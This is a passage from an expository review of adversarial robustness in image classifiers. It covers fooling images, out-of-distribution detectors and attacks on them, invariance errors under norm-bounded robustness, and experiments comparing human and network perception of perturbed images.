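Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only moves the effect to larger distances. With a constant of 10, the confidence in this example still reaches 99.3 percent at distance 100. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because inputs this far from the training images pass the threshold more easily than real images do.

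Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks have low confidence far from all the training images. Every class there has a score near zero, so its confidence is near one divided by the number of classes. High confidence far from the training images therefore depends on the classifier's design.

The theorem's rays can go on forever only if pixel values are unbounded, but real values stay between 0 and 1, including those in fooling images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until an ordinary network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, so most of the resulting inputs were not valid images. After they moved every value back into the range from 0 to 1, confidence was still above 95 percent for 98.7 percent of the MNIST inputs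 and 99.9 percent of the CIFAR-10 inputs. At a factor of 8.1, about 88 percent of the values end up at the maximum, so the images are mostly saturated, with darker specks.

Experiments thus show that high confidence is easy to find inside the limits as well, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't cover vision transformers, which are not piecewise linear, yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest network to fool in the SPOOF experiments. Growing scores are probably one of several causes of fooling images.

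### Training for low confidence

If ordinary training leaves confidence unconstrained far from the photographs, one remedy is to train on images from that region too. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the network's highest confidence on each one. This teaches the network to divide its confidence evenly among the existing classes, without adding a new class as retraining on fooling images does. Half of the noise images were training photographs with their pixels shuffled, and the other half were random values. The researchers then blurred all of them to give them smoother structure.

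This version is called CEDA. A second version, ACET, runs a 40-step attack on each noise image, changing each value by up to 0.3 to raise the network's confidence, and then applies the penalty to the result. The table gives the confidence that networks trained on CIFAR-10 assign to their top class, averaged over images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains images of objects from other classes.

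| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a 200-step attack | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 after an attack | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Neither CEDA nor ACET increased the error rate on ordinary test images. CEDA reduced confidence on noise to 0.1, the minimum for ten classes, but an attack on the noise raised it back to 0.985. Only ACET kept confidence low under attack. Low confidence on noise didn't carry over to photographs of unfamiliar objects, and confidence on CIFAR-100 images hardly changed.

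ACET also left some confident regions within the pixel limits. In the experiment with scaled noise, the CIFAR-10 network still assigned more than 95 percent confidence to 3.4 percent of the inputs, and a network trained on SVHN did so for 50.2 percent. The attack in the table stayed close to the kind of noise used in training, so its result is only weak evidence about confidence on evolved patterns or nearly blank images, which look quite different.

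Another approach uses disagreement between networks. Training images don't determine what a network does far from them, so different networks that fit the same images might give different answers there. Smith and Gal approximated a set of such networks by running one MNIST network many times with random units switched off (dropout). To map the results, they used a second network that turns any point on a plane into a digit-like image. The map had "holes" where the image was nonsense but every run gave the same digit with high confidence. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed only some of the holes.

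### Rejecting unusual logits and features

Other methods leave the network unchanged and check whether its internal response to an image looks normal. Bendale and Boult noticed that a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish, while a fooling image may raise only one. Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax as follows:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network labels correctly.
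2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a curve to the 20 largest distances. The curve gives the probability that a new image is too far away to belong to the class.
3. For a new image, lower the logits of the ten highest-scoring classes according to these probabilities, and give the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all 1,001 scores. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest confidence is below a threshold.

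The test set contained 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from classes that AlexNet had not learned and 15,000 fooling images from the 2014 study. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than softmax without a threshold.

The fooling images in that test had been optimized against ordinary softmax, not OpenMax. Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to be hard to fool, because an image would need a normal pattern across all 1,000 logits. They hoped that any image that fooled it would also look like its class to people.

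Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, showed that neither expectation holds. They started from two evolved patterns and two images of random noise, all of which OpenMax labelled "unknown" on GoogLeNet, and changed the pixels step by step to bring the logits closer to a target. OpenMax accepted the image as the intended class in 73 to 82 percent of attempts when the target was a very high logit for that class and very low ones for the rest, and in 95 to 98 percent when the target was the class average that OpenMax itself uses. The altered noise images still looked like noise. Each attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so the results show that OpenMax accepted the images, not that it did so with high confidence.

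The Mahalanobis detector applies a similar idea to hidden layers. As *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes it, the method computes the average feature vector *μ*_c of each class at a given layer, and a matrix Σ that records how features vary around these averages. An image with features *f* gets the score

−(*f* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*_c) for the closest class *c*.

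The matrix makes distance depend on direction. If features normally vary by 2 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 is half the usual variation in the first direction but ten times that in the second. The full method combines the scores from several layers. Nearest-neighbour detectors are simpler and measure the distance from an image's features to those of the closest training images.

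Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen foreign one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a result near 0 means the detector ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tested three detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and SVHN as the foreign ones. They then attacked both sets with 1,000 gradient steps and a budget of 8/255, making familiar images score as foreign and foreign images as familiar:

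| Detector | Ordinary network | Under attack | Adversarially trained network | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.8% | 1.4% | 85.1% | 19.7% |
| OpenMax | 94.7% | 2.8% | 86.5% | 26.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.1% | 0.6% | 88.2% | 27.5% |

The Mahalanobis detector was nearly perfect on unaltered images but failed under attack. Measuring distance in feature space doesn't protect the detector, because an attacker who can use the network's gradients can change the features as well as the logits. Adversarial training helped, but all three detectors still did worse than guessing.

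### Estimating how likely an image is

A more direct solution is to use a generative model to estimate p(image), the probability of the image itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a low p(image) could identify fooling images, but in 2014 no generative model could handle data as complex as ImageNet.

Four years later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a model that can calculate the exact probability density it assigns to an image. They measured this in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a more likely image. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 on SVHN images, which show house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in an image, this difference means that the model assigned a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability density of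 a typical CIFAR-10 image.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which assigned 2.958 bits to new clothing pictures and 1.833 to MNIST digits (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to images unlike those they were trained on. The effect runs in only one direction, since Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

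Nalisnick and colleagues traced the difference partly to the averages and variances of the pixel values in each collection. A simple bell-curve model shows how this can happen. If an image consists of 3,072 independent values, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, almost every random image lies about 55 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, although typical images are far from it. A rule that rejects low densities would always accept an image at the centre, and images from another collection can have high densities for the same reason if their pixel values vary less than those of the training images. A nearly blank image might also have a high density, which would make a density threshold a poor defence against some fooling images.

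### Recent detectors under attack

OpenOOD, the main benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, tests them on natural differences between datasets, as *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out. A detector can therefore rank highly even if it has no resistance to attack. In Mirzaei and Mathis's experiments, a detector called DHM separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 perfectly, but its AUROC fell from 100 percent to 1.8 percent under attack.

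*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) compares newer methods. The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same confidence as logits of 1 and −4, but their energy scores are about 10 and 1. fDBD estimates an image's distance to the decision boundary, on the assumption that foreign images tend to lie closer to it. PRO, from 2025, perturbs each image to lower its score before judging it, because the scores of foreign images usually fall further.

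Their own method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes the median score. If the median is high enough, ROSS raises it further, and the increase is larger when the copies' scores agree closely. The table gives the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 against six foreign datasets when an attack makes the foreign images score as familiar:

| Detector | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
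|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| PRO with fDBD | 74.9% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, only ROSS did better than guessing, but it reached just 44.7 percent with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset. The attack followed the gradient of the underlying fDBD score rather than the finished ROSS score, so an attack aimed at ROSS itself might lower these figures.

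Mirzaei and Mathis's method, AROS, has the best result under attack. It starts from an adversarially trained network and creates artificial foreign examples by sampling unlikely points in the feature space of the last hidden layer. It then adds a layer that behaves like a physical system with stable resting points, so that small disturbances in the features should die out. Across 15 pairs of datasets, AROS averaged 82.0 percent on unaltered images and 74.0 percent under attack. The next best detector averaged 44.4 percent under attack.

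Most of this robustness depends on the training loss that enforces stability. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced it with an ordinary loss, the AUROC under attack for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 80.1 to 17.6 percent. The layer may dampen perturbations, but it could also dampen the gradients that the attack needs, as defensive distillation did. Two stronger sets of attacks lowered the 80.1 percent only to 78.9 and 76.4, which is some evidence against hidden gradients. An attack designed for AROS would be a better test.

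*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that detecting an attack that ignores the detector is weak evidence that the detector works. It studies a score based on how stable a network's output is under small changes to the image, and attacks the network and the score together. When the attack put enough weight on keeping the output stable, the score no longer detected it. But the attack then changed the network's label for only 9 percent of images at a budget of 8/255, compared with 100 percent for an attack that ignored the score. An attacker with a small budget may therefore have to choose between changing the label and avoiding detection, although the paper did not test stronger combined attacks.

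Apart from the attack on OpenMax, these tests of detectors make only small changes to photographs. A search for fooling images that starts from static or a blank canvas can change every pixel by any amount, and it could also include the detector's score in what it maximizes. The recent detectors' results against small changes therefore probably overstate how well they would reject fooling images made to get past them.

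## When the true class changes and the prediction does not

An invariance error occurs when a picture is changed into one of another class but the classifier still predicts the old class. Rejecting unusual images may not help against these errors, because the changed picture can look normal.

### The same scores for a different picture

An ImageNet classifier reduces the 150,528 values of a photograph to 1,000 logits, so very many images must share any given set of logits. This is harmless if those images all show the same kind of object. To find out whether they do, Jacobsen and colleagues built an *invertible* network in 2018, which produces as many output values as the image has pixel values. Each output corresponds to exactly one image, so a computer can run the network backwards to recover the image from the output. A fixed set of 1,000 output values, *z*ₛ, serves as the logits, and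 the classification ignores the rest, *z*ₙ. The network mislabelled 29.5 percent of ImageNet validation photographs, about as many as the standard networks VGG19 (28.7 percent) and ResNet18 (30.4 percent).

The experiment combines two photographs, A and B:

1. Run A through the network and keep its logits, *z*ₛ.
2. Run B through the network and keep its other values, *z*ₙ.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards to get a new image.

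The resulting image had exactly A's logits but looked like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts, rather than showing A's object in B's setting. The network therefore gives it A's label with A's confidence, and a detector that uses only the logits, such as OpenMax, can't distinguish it from A.

An ordinary ResNet-152 had the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image over 3,000 gradient steps until its logits nearly matched those of a different photograph. (Similar matching works at the hidden layers of ordinary networks, and other researchers have shown people such matched images, called model metamers.)

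Compared with B, these images are also sensitivity errors, but because the network is invertible, the class information can be located. On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on *z*ₙ alone. It mislabelled 0.34 percent of test digits, compared with 0.39 percent for the network's own logits, so *z*ₙ, which the network does not use for its prediction, identified the digit as accurately as the logits did.

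### Why ordinary training allows it

The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, depends only on the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues used information theory to show what it leaves out. The mutual information *I*(*y*; *x*) is the number of bits that an image *x* reveals about its label *y*. Because an invertible network loses nothing,

*I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *z*ₛ) + *I*(*y*; *z*ₙ | *z*ₛ).

The last term is the information about the digit that *z*ₙ adds once *z*ₛ is known. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits. Cross-entropy training raises the first term, which reaches 3.3 bits once the logits identify every training digit. The last term is then zero. *z*ₙ may still contain a duplicate of all 3.3 bits, but using it would not lower the loss. An edit can then change the duplicate information, and with it the digit that people see, without changing the logits.

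The proposed loss removes the duplicate class information from *z*ₙ. A second classifier learns to predict the label from *z*ₙ, while the network learns to label images correctly and to make the second classifier fail. Another term pushes *z*ₛ and *z*ₙ towards statistical independence. Because the network is invertible, it can't discard the class information and has to move it into the logits, *z*ₛ.

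With the new loss, the second classifier's error on MNIST rose from 0.34 to 27.7 percent, while the error of the logits stayed at 0.38 percent. Guessing would be wrong about 90 percent of the time, so the second classifier could still identify most digits from *z*ₙ. Even so, when the researchers kept the logits fixed and gradually replaced one digit's *z*ₙ with another's, the handwriting style changed but the digit did not, as intended.

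They also made two versions of MNIST with an easy shortcut. In one, the position of a single added pixel gave away the class of every training digit. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture. The test images had no added pixel in the first version and randomly assigned textures in the second. All the networks made almost no errors on the training images, but their test errors were high:

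| Network and training loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Removing one pixel leaves the digit unchanged, so these failures count as sensitivity errors, but they happen because the network has learned to ignore the digit's shape. The paper reports that the new loss improves on the ResNet by about 38 and 28 percentage points. Within the same invertible design, the improvements are 22 and 14 points. The researchers tested the loss only on digits.

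### Why no single radius prevents both errors

For an image *x*, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that alters the true class as

ε*(*x*) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which *O*(*x* + δ) is a class other than *O*(*x*).

A norm agrees with human judgment about a given image *x* if every image of the same class is closer to *x* than any image of another class. The usual norms don't meet this condition. In one ImageNet example, a change with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

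Suppose the nearest image of a 5 is at a distance of 4 from a handwritten 3, while the same 3 shifted sideways is at a distance of 9. Training the network to keep its label within a radius of 3 does not cover the shifted 3, so the network may still mislabel it, which is a sensitivity error. Training it to keep its label within a radius of 9 makes it label the 5 as a 3, which is an invariance error. Any radius leaves at least one of these problems.

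If training succeeds, a radius above ε* guarantees an invariance error, but a radius below it only makes a sensitivity error possible. The network may still label the shifted 3 correctly because its training data included shifted digits. The argument therefore shows that robustness within a norm budget can't be enough, but not that every classifier must make one of the two errors.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as classifying perfectly. If a distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program with one labelled example per class could classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the closest example.

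*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, gives a simple example of the trade-off. Suppose a program turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before a network classifies a digit. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so small changes disappear at this step and the system is very robust under L-infinity. But someone can use a pixel value of 0.49 to draw the extra strokes that turn a 1 into a 4. People see a 4, but the program turns the new strokes black, so the network receives the same 1 as before.

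The same paper returns to the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with a classifier that measures distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost always right on random test points, because those ten coordinates usually contribute little to the distance. Changing only them, by a total of about 0.7, moves a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's label, which is an invariance error. Shifting enough of an outer point's length into the ten coordinates keeps it on the outer sphere but lowers the measured distance until the classifier labels it "inner", which is a sensitivity error. Both errors come from the ignored coordinates, but a test for only one kind would find failures on only one of the spheres.

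### Digits that people relabel and robust networks do not

To measure the trade-off, Tramèr and colleagues edited MNIST digits without using any network's predictions. For each test digit, a program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, then chose the closest match. For L-infinity, it then moved every pixel's value towards the match by at most 0.3 or 0.4. For L0, it grouped the pixels that differed strongly from the match into clusters and copied only some of them, using an image generator to choose the combination that looked most like a real digit. The successful L0 edits changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also redrew 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on changes.

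Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unedited. An edit counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw it agreed on the same new digit. Of the L0 edits, 55 percent succeeded. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, 21 percent of the automated edits and 26 percent of the hand-made ones succeeded. At 0.4, the rates were 37 percent for automated edits and 88 percent for hand-made ones. The program therefore missed many possible class changes at 0.4, so its failure to change a digit's class is weak evidence that no edit within the budget can change it.

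The researchers then ran six networks on the automated edits that had changed people's labels. The table also gives each network's robust accuracy in the usual sense, under attacks that try to change its label:

| Network | Robust accuracy, L0 budget of 25 pixels | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement with people, L0 edits | Agreement, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement, L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
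| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 45% | 8% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 43% | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity 0.3 | 0% | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget of 2 | 40% | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All six networks agreed with people on 99 percent of unedited digits. On the edited ones, the undefended network agreed with people more often than any defended network did. The two networks with high robust accuracy at 0.3 never agreed with people on edits of that size. However, low robustness didn't always come with high agreement. The L2-trained network had almost no robustness under L-infinity but agreed with people on only 5 percent of the 0.3 edits. Only about 20 of the 100 automated edits at 0.3 succeeded, so these percentages come from few images.

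A more controlled comparison used one network design with training budgets from 0 to 0.4. Larger budgets reduced agreement with people on the L-infinity edits, and even networks trained with a budget below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. The harm extended to edits larger than the training budget, where the protection no longer held. For example, a network trained at 0.2 had only 6 percent robust accuracy at 0.3, but it still did worse than an undefended network on edits of 0.3 and above.

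Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee. Its designers had proved that, for 87 percent of MNIST test digits, no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 would alter the network's correct prediction. On the 100 automated edits at 0.4, the network gave the digit's original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the 50 hand-made edits, it agreed with them 12 percent of the time. People had kept the original label for the same percentages of edits, so the network was right almost only when the true class had stayed the same.

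The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same across a region where the true class changes. If each pixel can change by up to 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which leaves only a fifth of the original contrast. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore such large changes and still label ordinary test digits correctly, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute partly to how MNIST was made. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an unlimited supply of digits prepared this way might not include the edited ones. A network can keep the same label across a wide region around each training digit because no training image in that region has a different label.

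The network also needs a feature that survives large changes and predicts the labels of new digits. The paper calls such features *overly robust* if they predict the class in the dataset but not in the wider task. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but it is a poor predictor of 8s in handwriting generally.

They also constructed an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1, that contains both kinds of misleading feature:

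- The first input value is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. A change of just over 0.5 can reverse it.
- The second is +1 or −1. In the wider world it matches the class barely more often than chance, but in the cleaned-up dataset it almost always does.
- Many further values each contain a faint trace of the class, which is also stronger in the dataset than in the wider world.

The most accurate classifier for the dataset uses all of these values, but tiny coordinated changes to the faint ones can change its prediction. A classifier that uses only the second value is almost as accurate, and no L-infinity change of up to 0.99 alters its prediction. But changes of that size can always reverse the first value, and with it the true class, so this classifier can be wrong on every input changed in this way. The faint values are like the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, and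 the second value is their opposite, so a classifier can make either kind of mistake and still be accurate on the dataset.

A designer who knows that a feature should not matter can vary it at random during training, which is called data augmentation. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted MNIST digits before adding adversarial noise. This made robustness to large budgets harder to achieve, as expected if that robustness had depended on the digits' uniformity. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the edited digits, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

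Another remedy is to train on invariance errors directly. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error when a network trains on both at once, but advises against training on one kind after the other. It also reports that the earlier algorithm for generating invariance errors did not label them correctly, so the study used human labels. Because people must label the training images, this remedy is laborious for larger datasets.

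### Large changes to photographs

Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, where it is easy to turn one class into another. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. They expected the trade-off to appear on other datasets once similarly robust networks existed for them.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for invariance errors on ImageNet. Their algorithm starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and moves towards a target photograph, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement along the gradient of the loss, since movement at right angles to the gradient hardly changes the network's confidence in "goose". It then adds a small correction that raises this confidence, and it stops if the confidence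 falls too far. The final image looked like the terrier, but the network still labelled it "goose" with high confidence.

For an undefended ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference between the final images and their targets was only 0.008 per value. The terrier that the network classifies as a goose is therefore also an ordinary adversarial example. The new finding is that confidence in the source class stays high along the straight line from the source photograph to the final image. With a standard targeted attack, by contrast, confidence in the target class falls almost to zero between the perturbed image and a real photograph of that class.

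The researchers also measured confidence in the source class over triangles of mixtures, whose corners are the source photograph and two final images. They compared undefended networks with networks adversarially trained at 4/255, including versions of DeiT-S, a vision transformer:

| Network | Difference from target | Confidence, source photograph | Confidence, straight lines | Confidence, triangles |
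|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, undefended | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The ResNet results fit the trade-off. After adversarial training, the final images had to differ more from their targets, but the region of high confidence filled much more of each triangle. In the transformer results, which do not fit the trade-off, confidence over the triangles was 80 percent of the confidence on the source photograph before adversarial training and 78 percent after it. The experiment also had no human participants, and some of the final images for the adversarially trained networks contained visible traces of the source.

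More recent work starts from a photograph and alters it increasingly without choosing a target. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used ten photographs from each of 12 classes and found images far from the originals that produced the same activation in the class's output unit of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In Borji's 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with 45 percent robust accuracy kept its original label on every heavily altered image, as did the undefended network. Because the undefended network already failed every time, this comparison shows that adversarial training didn't help but can't show whether it did harm. The five participants chose "cannot tell" about 80 percent of the time for the most heavily altered images, so most of these are fooling images rather than invariance errors.

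### The customary budget

The usual budget for photographs is 8/255, which may be too small to change the true class. Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 10 and 13 times as large.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues judged that CIFAR-10 images keep their class under perturbations of 8/255, that some partly change class at 16/255, and that many change class at 32/255. In one of their examples at 16/255, a frog looks partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still requires the label "frog". When the training budget was raised from 8/255 to 16/255, a standard method's accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 81.1 to 64.9 percent.

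Their alternative penalizes some perturbations for changing the image's appearance and trains the network to keep the original label on the resulting images. For other large perturbations that may change the class, it trains the network towards a mixture of its predictions for the original image and for an even more strongly perturbed version. They report better robust accuracy than earlier methods at 8/255 and 16/255. They did not measure whether the network changes its label when people would change theirs, because that would require human labels.

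Later evidence suggests that even a perturbation of 8/255 can change or obscure an image's true class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71 percent robust accuracy at that budget. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled it. The researchers judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39 percent of the 727, or about 280 images (just under 3 percent of the test set), the network and most of the people chose the same new class. In most of the others, no object was clear. The people's average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the perturbed images than on the originals, so the low resolution of CIFAR-10 can't explain all of their mistakes.

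*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two similar cases at 8/255, in which a house became a road and a sea became a mountain. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, mostly chose the same new class as the network. Two images and an informal vote are anecdotal evidence, but they agree with the larger study.

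The network changed its label on these images along with the people, so they are not invariance errors. They show that ε* is below 8/255 for some photographs. A network that had kept the original labels on those 280 images would have had a higher robust accuracy despite being wrong about what they showed. Bartoldson and colleagues examined only images that had fooled their network, and assumed that people would label the other 7,371 correctly. Any invariance errors in their test would be among those 7,371 images.

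## How human and network decision boundaries differ

If people and a robust network give an attacked image the same new class, their decision boundaries are in roughly the same place near that image. People clearly disagree with a network that confidently labels static "robin". Researchers map these agreements and disagreements by using networks to make images and then showing them to people. The results depend heavily on the test setup.

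### Conditions for a fair comparison

A classifier has to pick a class, but a person can say that a picture shows nothing. If an experiment makes people choose between two labels, they will pick one even if they see no object, and random guesses will match the network's label 50 percent of the time. A fair test gives people and the network the same list of answers, or lets both reject every class.

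Viewing time matters because most image networks process a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last, whereas the human visual cortex also has many connections that run backwards. People also move their eyes over a picture. Showing the picture for less than a tenth of a second and then covering it with a random pattern limits this extra processing. It also causes people to make mistakes on ordinary photographs, which makes small effects easier to measure, but the results are weaker evidence about normal vision.

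Image size matters because human eyesight is sharp only near the centre of gaze. Screens also round off very small changes, and Zhou and Firestone point out that perturbations like the one in the panda example are often too small to change any pixel value on a monitor. If people don't respond to them, the reason may be unrelated to how people recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because networks also fail after changes in colour or pose that anyone can see.

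Equal search effort is the hardest condition to meet. An attack that uses a ResNet-50's gradients typically changes the network's label with a perturbation of L2 length about 0.1. No such figure exists for people, because nobody can compute gradients through a person. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) therefore makes images with one network and compares people with a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, so that the search has direct access to neither the people nor the second network. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the second network shares its design and training images with the one under attack.

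### A glimpse of a perturbed photograph

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten random patterns. In each session people chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations came from an attack on ten ImageNet networks at once, with an added layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations were visible to people and changed each pixel value by 32/255, four times the usual limit.

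To test whether any visible noise would cause errors, the researchers also added each perturbation to its photograph upside down. This keeps the amount and type of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. On two networks that the attack had not used, the flipped perturbations changed the answer in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases, while the original ones succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time.

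People also made more errors with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same experiment, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

An aligned perturbation could cause these errors just by hiding an important detail. In another condition, Elsayed and colleagues showed people a picture of neither class, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog", and required them to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups, so the perturbations did push them towards a particular class, but the bias was statistically significant only for the faster responses.

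Elsayed and colleagues argued that these were real mistakes, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. Their direct evidence was only the images themselves and an email survey of 13 people. In a later test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate on cats and dogs was 13.5 percent with the aligned perturbations and 8.9 percent with the flipped ones. As Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge, part of the original effect may therefore have come from hidden details.

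### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. If both versions show the same omelette, the omelette gives no reason to choose one over the other, so even a faint influence from the perturbation can affect the choice.

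Three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, compared different pairs:

- In one, both versions showed an object of the class in question, such as a cat, with one perturbed to look more like a cat to networks and the other less. People chose the predicted version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. The perturbation might simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.
- In another, one version of an unrelated photograph had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. The bias was 5 to 7 points. The aligned version looked more distorted, although a control experiment indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.
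- In the last, one version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The bias was again 5 to 7 points. People chose differently from the same pair depending on which class the question named, which rules out a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures.

At the smallest perturbation size, 2/255, people in the last experiment made the predicted choice 52 percent of the time, while a network that had not been used to create the attack did so 85.3 percent of the time when given the same two-way choice. The human effect is reliable but tiny, at about a fifth of the typical variation between participants.

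These experiments measure which of two pictures people prefer, not whether they change an image's label. When people classified single images, they made few errors even with perturbations of 16/255. The equivalent in a network would be a perturbation that slightly raises the logit for "cat" but leaves the image well inside the region the network labels "omelette".

The attack also favoured patterns that people might respond to, because it averaged the logits of six networks and looked for perturbations that still worked after random rotation, resizing and shifting. Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest attacks on a single network often use that network's quirks, which this procedure would mostly filter out. The results therefore suggest that people are slightly sensitive to some of the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, but not that every adversarial perturbation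 affects people.

In a further experiment, 396 people chose which of two versions of a photograph looked more like the target class. One version had been perturbed using vision transformers and the other using convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. People favoured the transformers' perturbations by about 0.9 standard deviations. These perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, but the correlation between edge strength and people's choices was only 0.16, so edges explain little of the preference.

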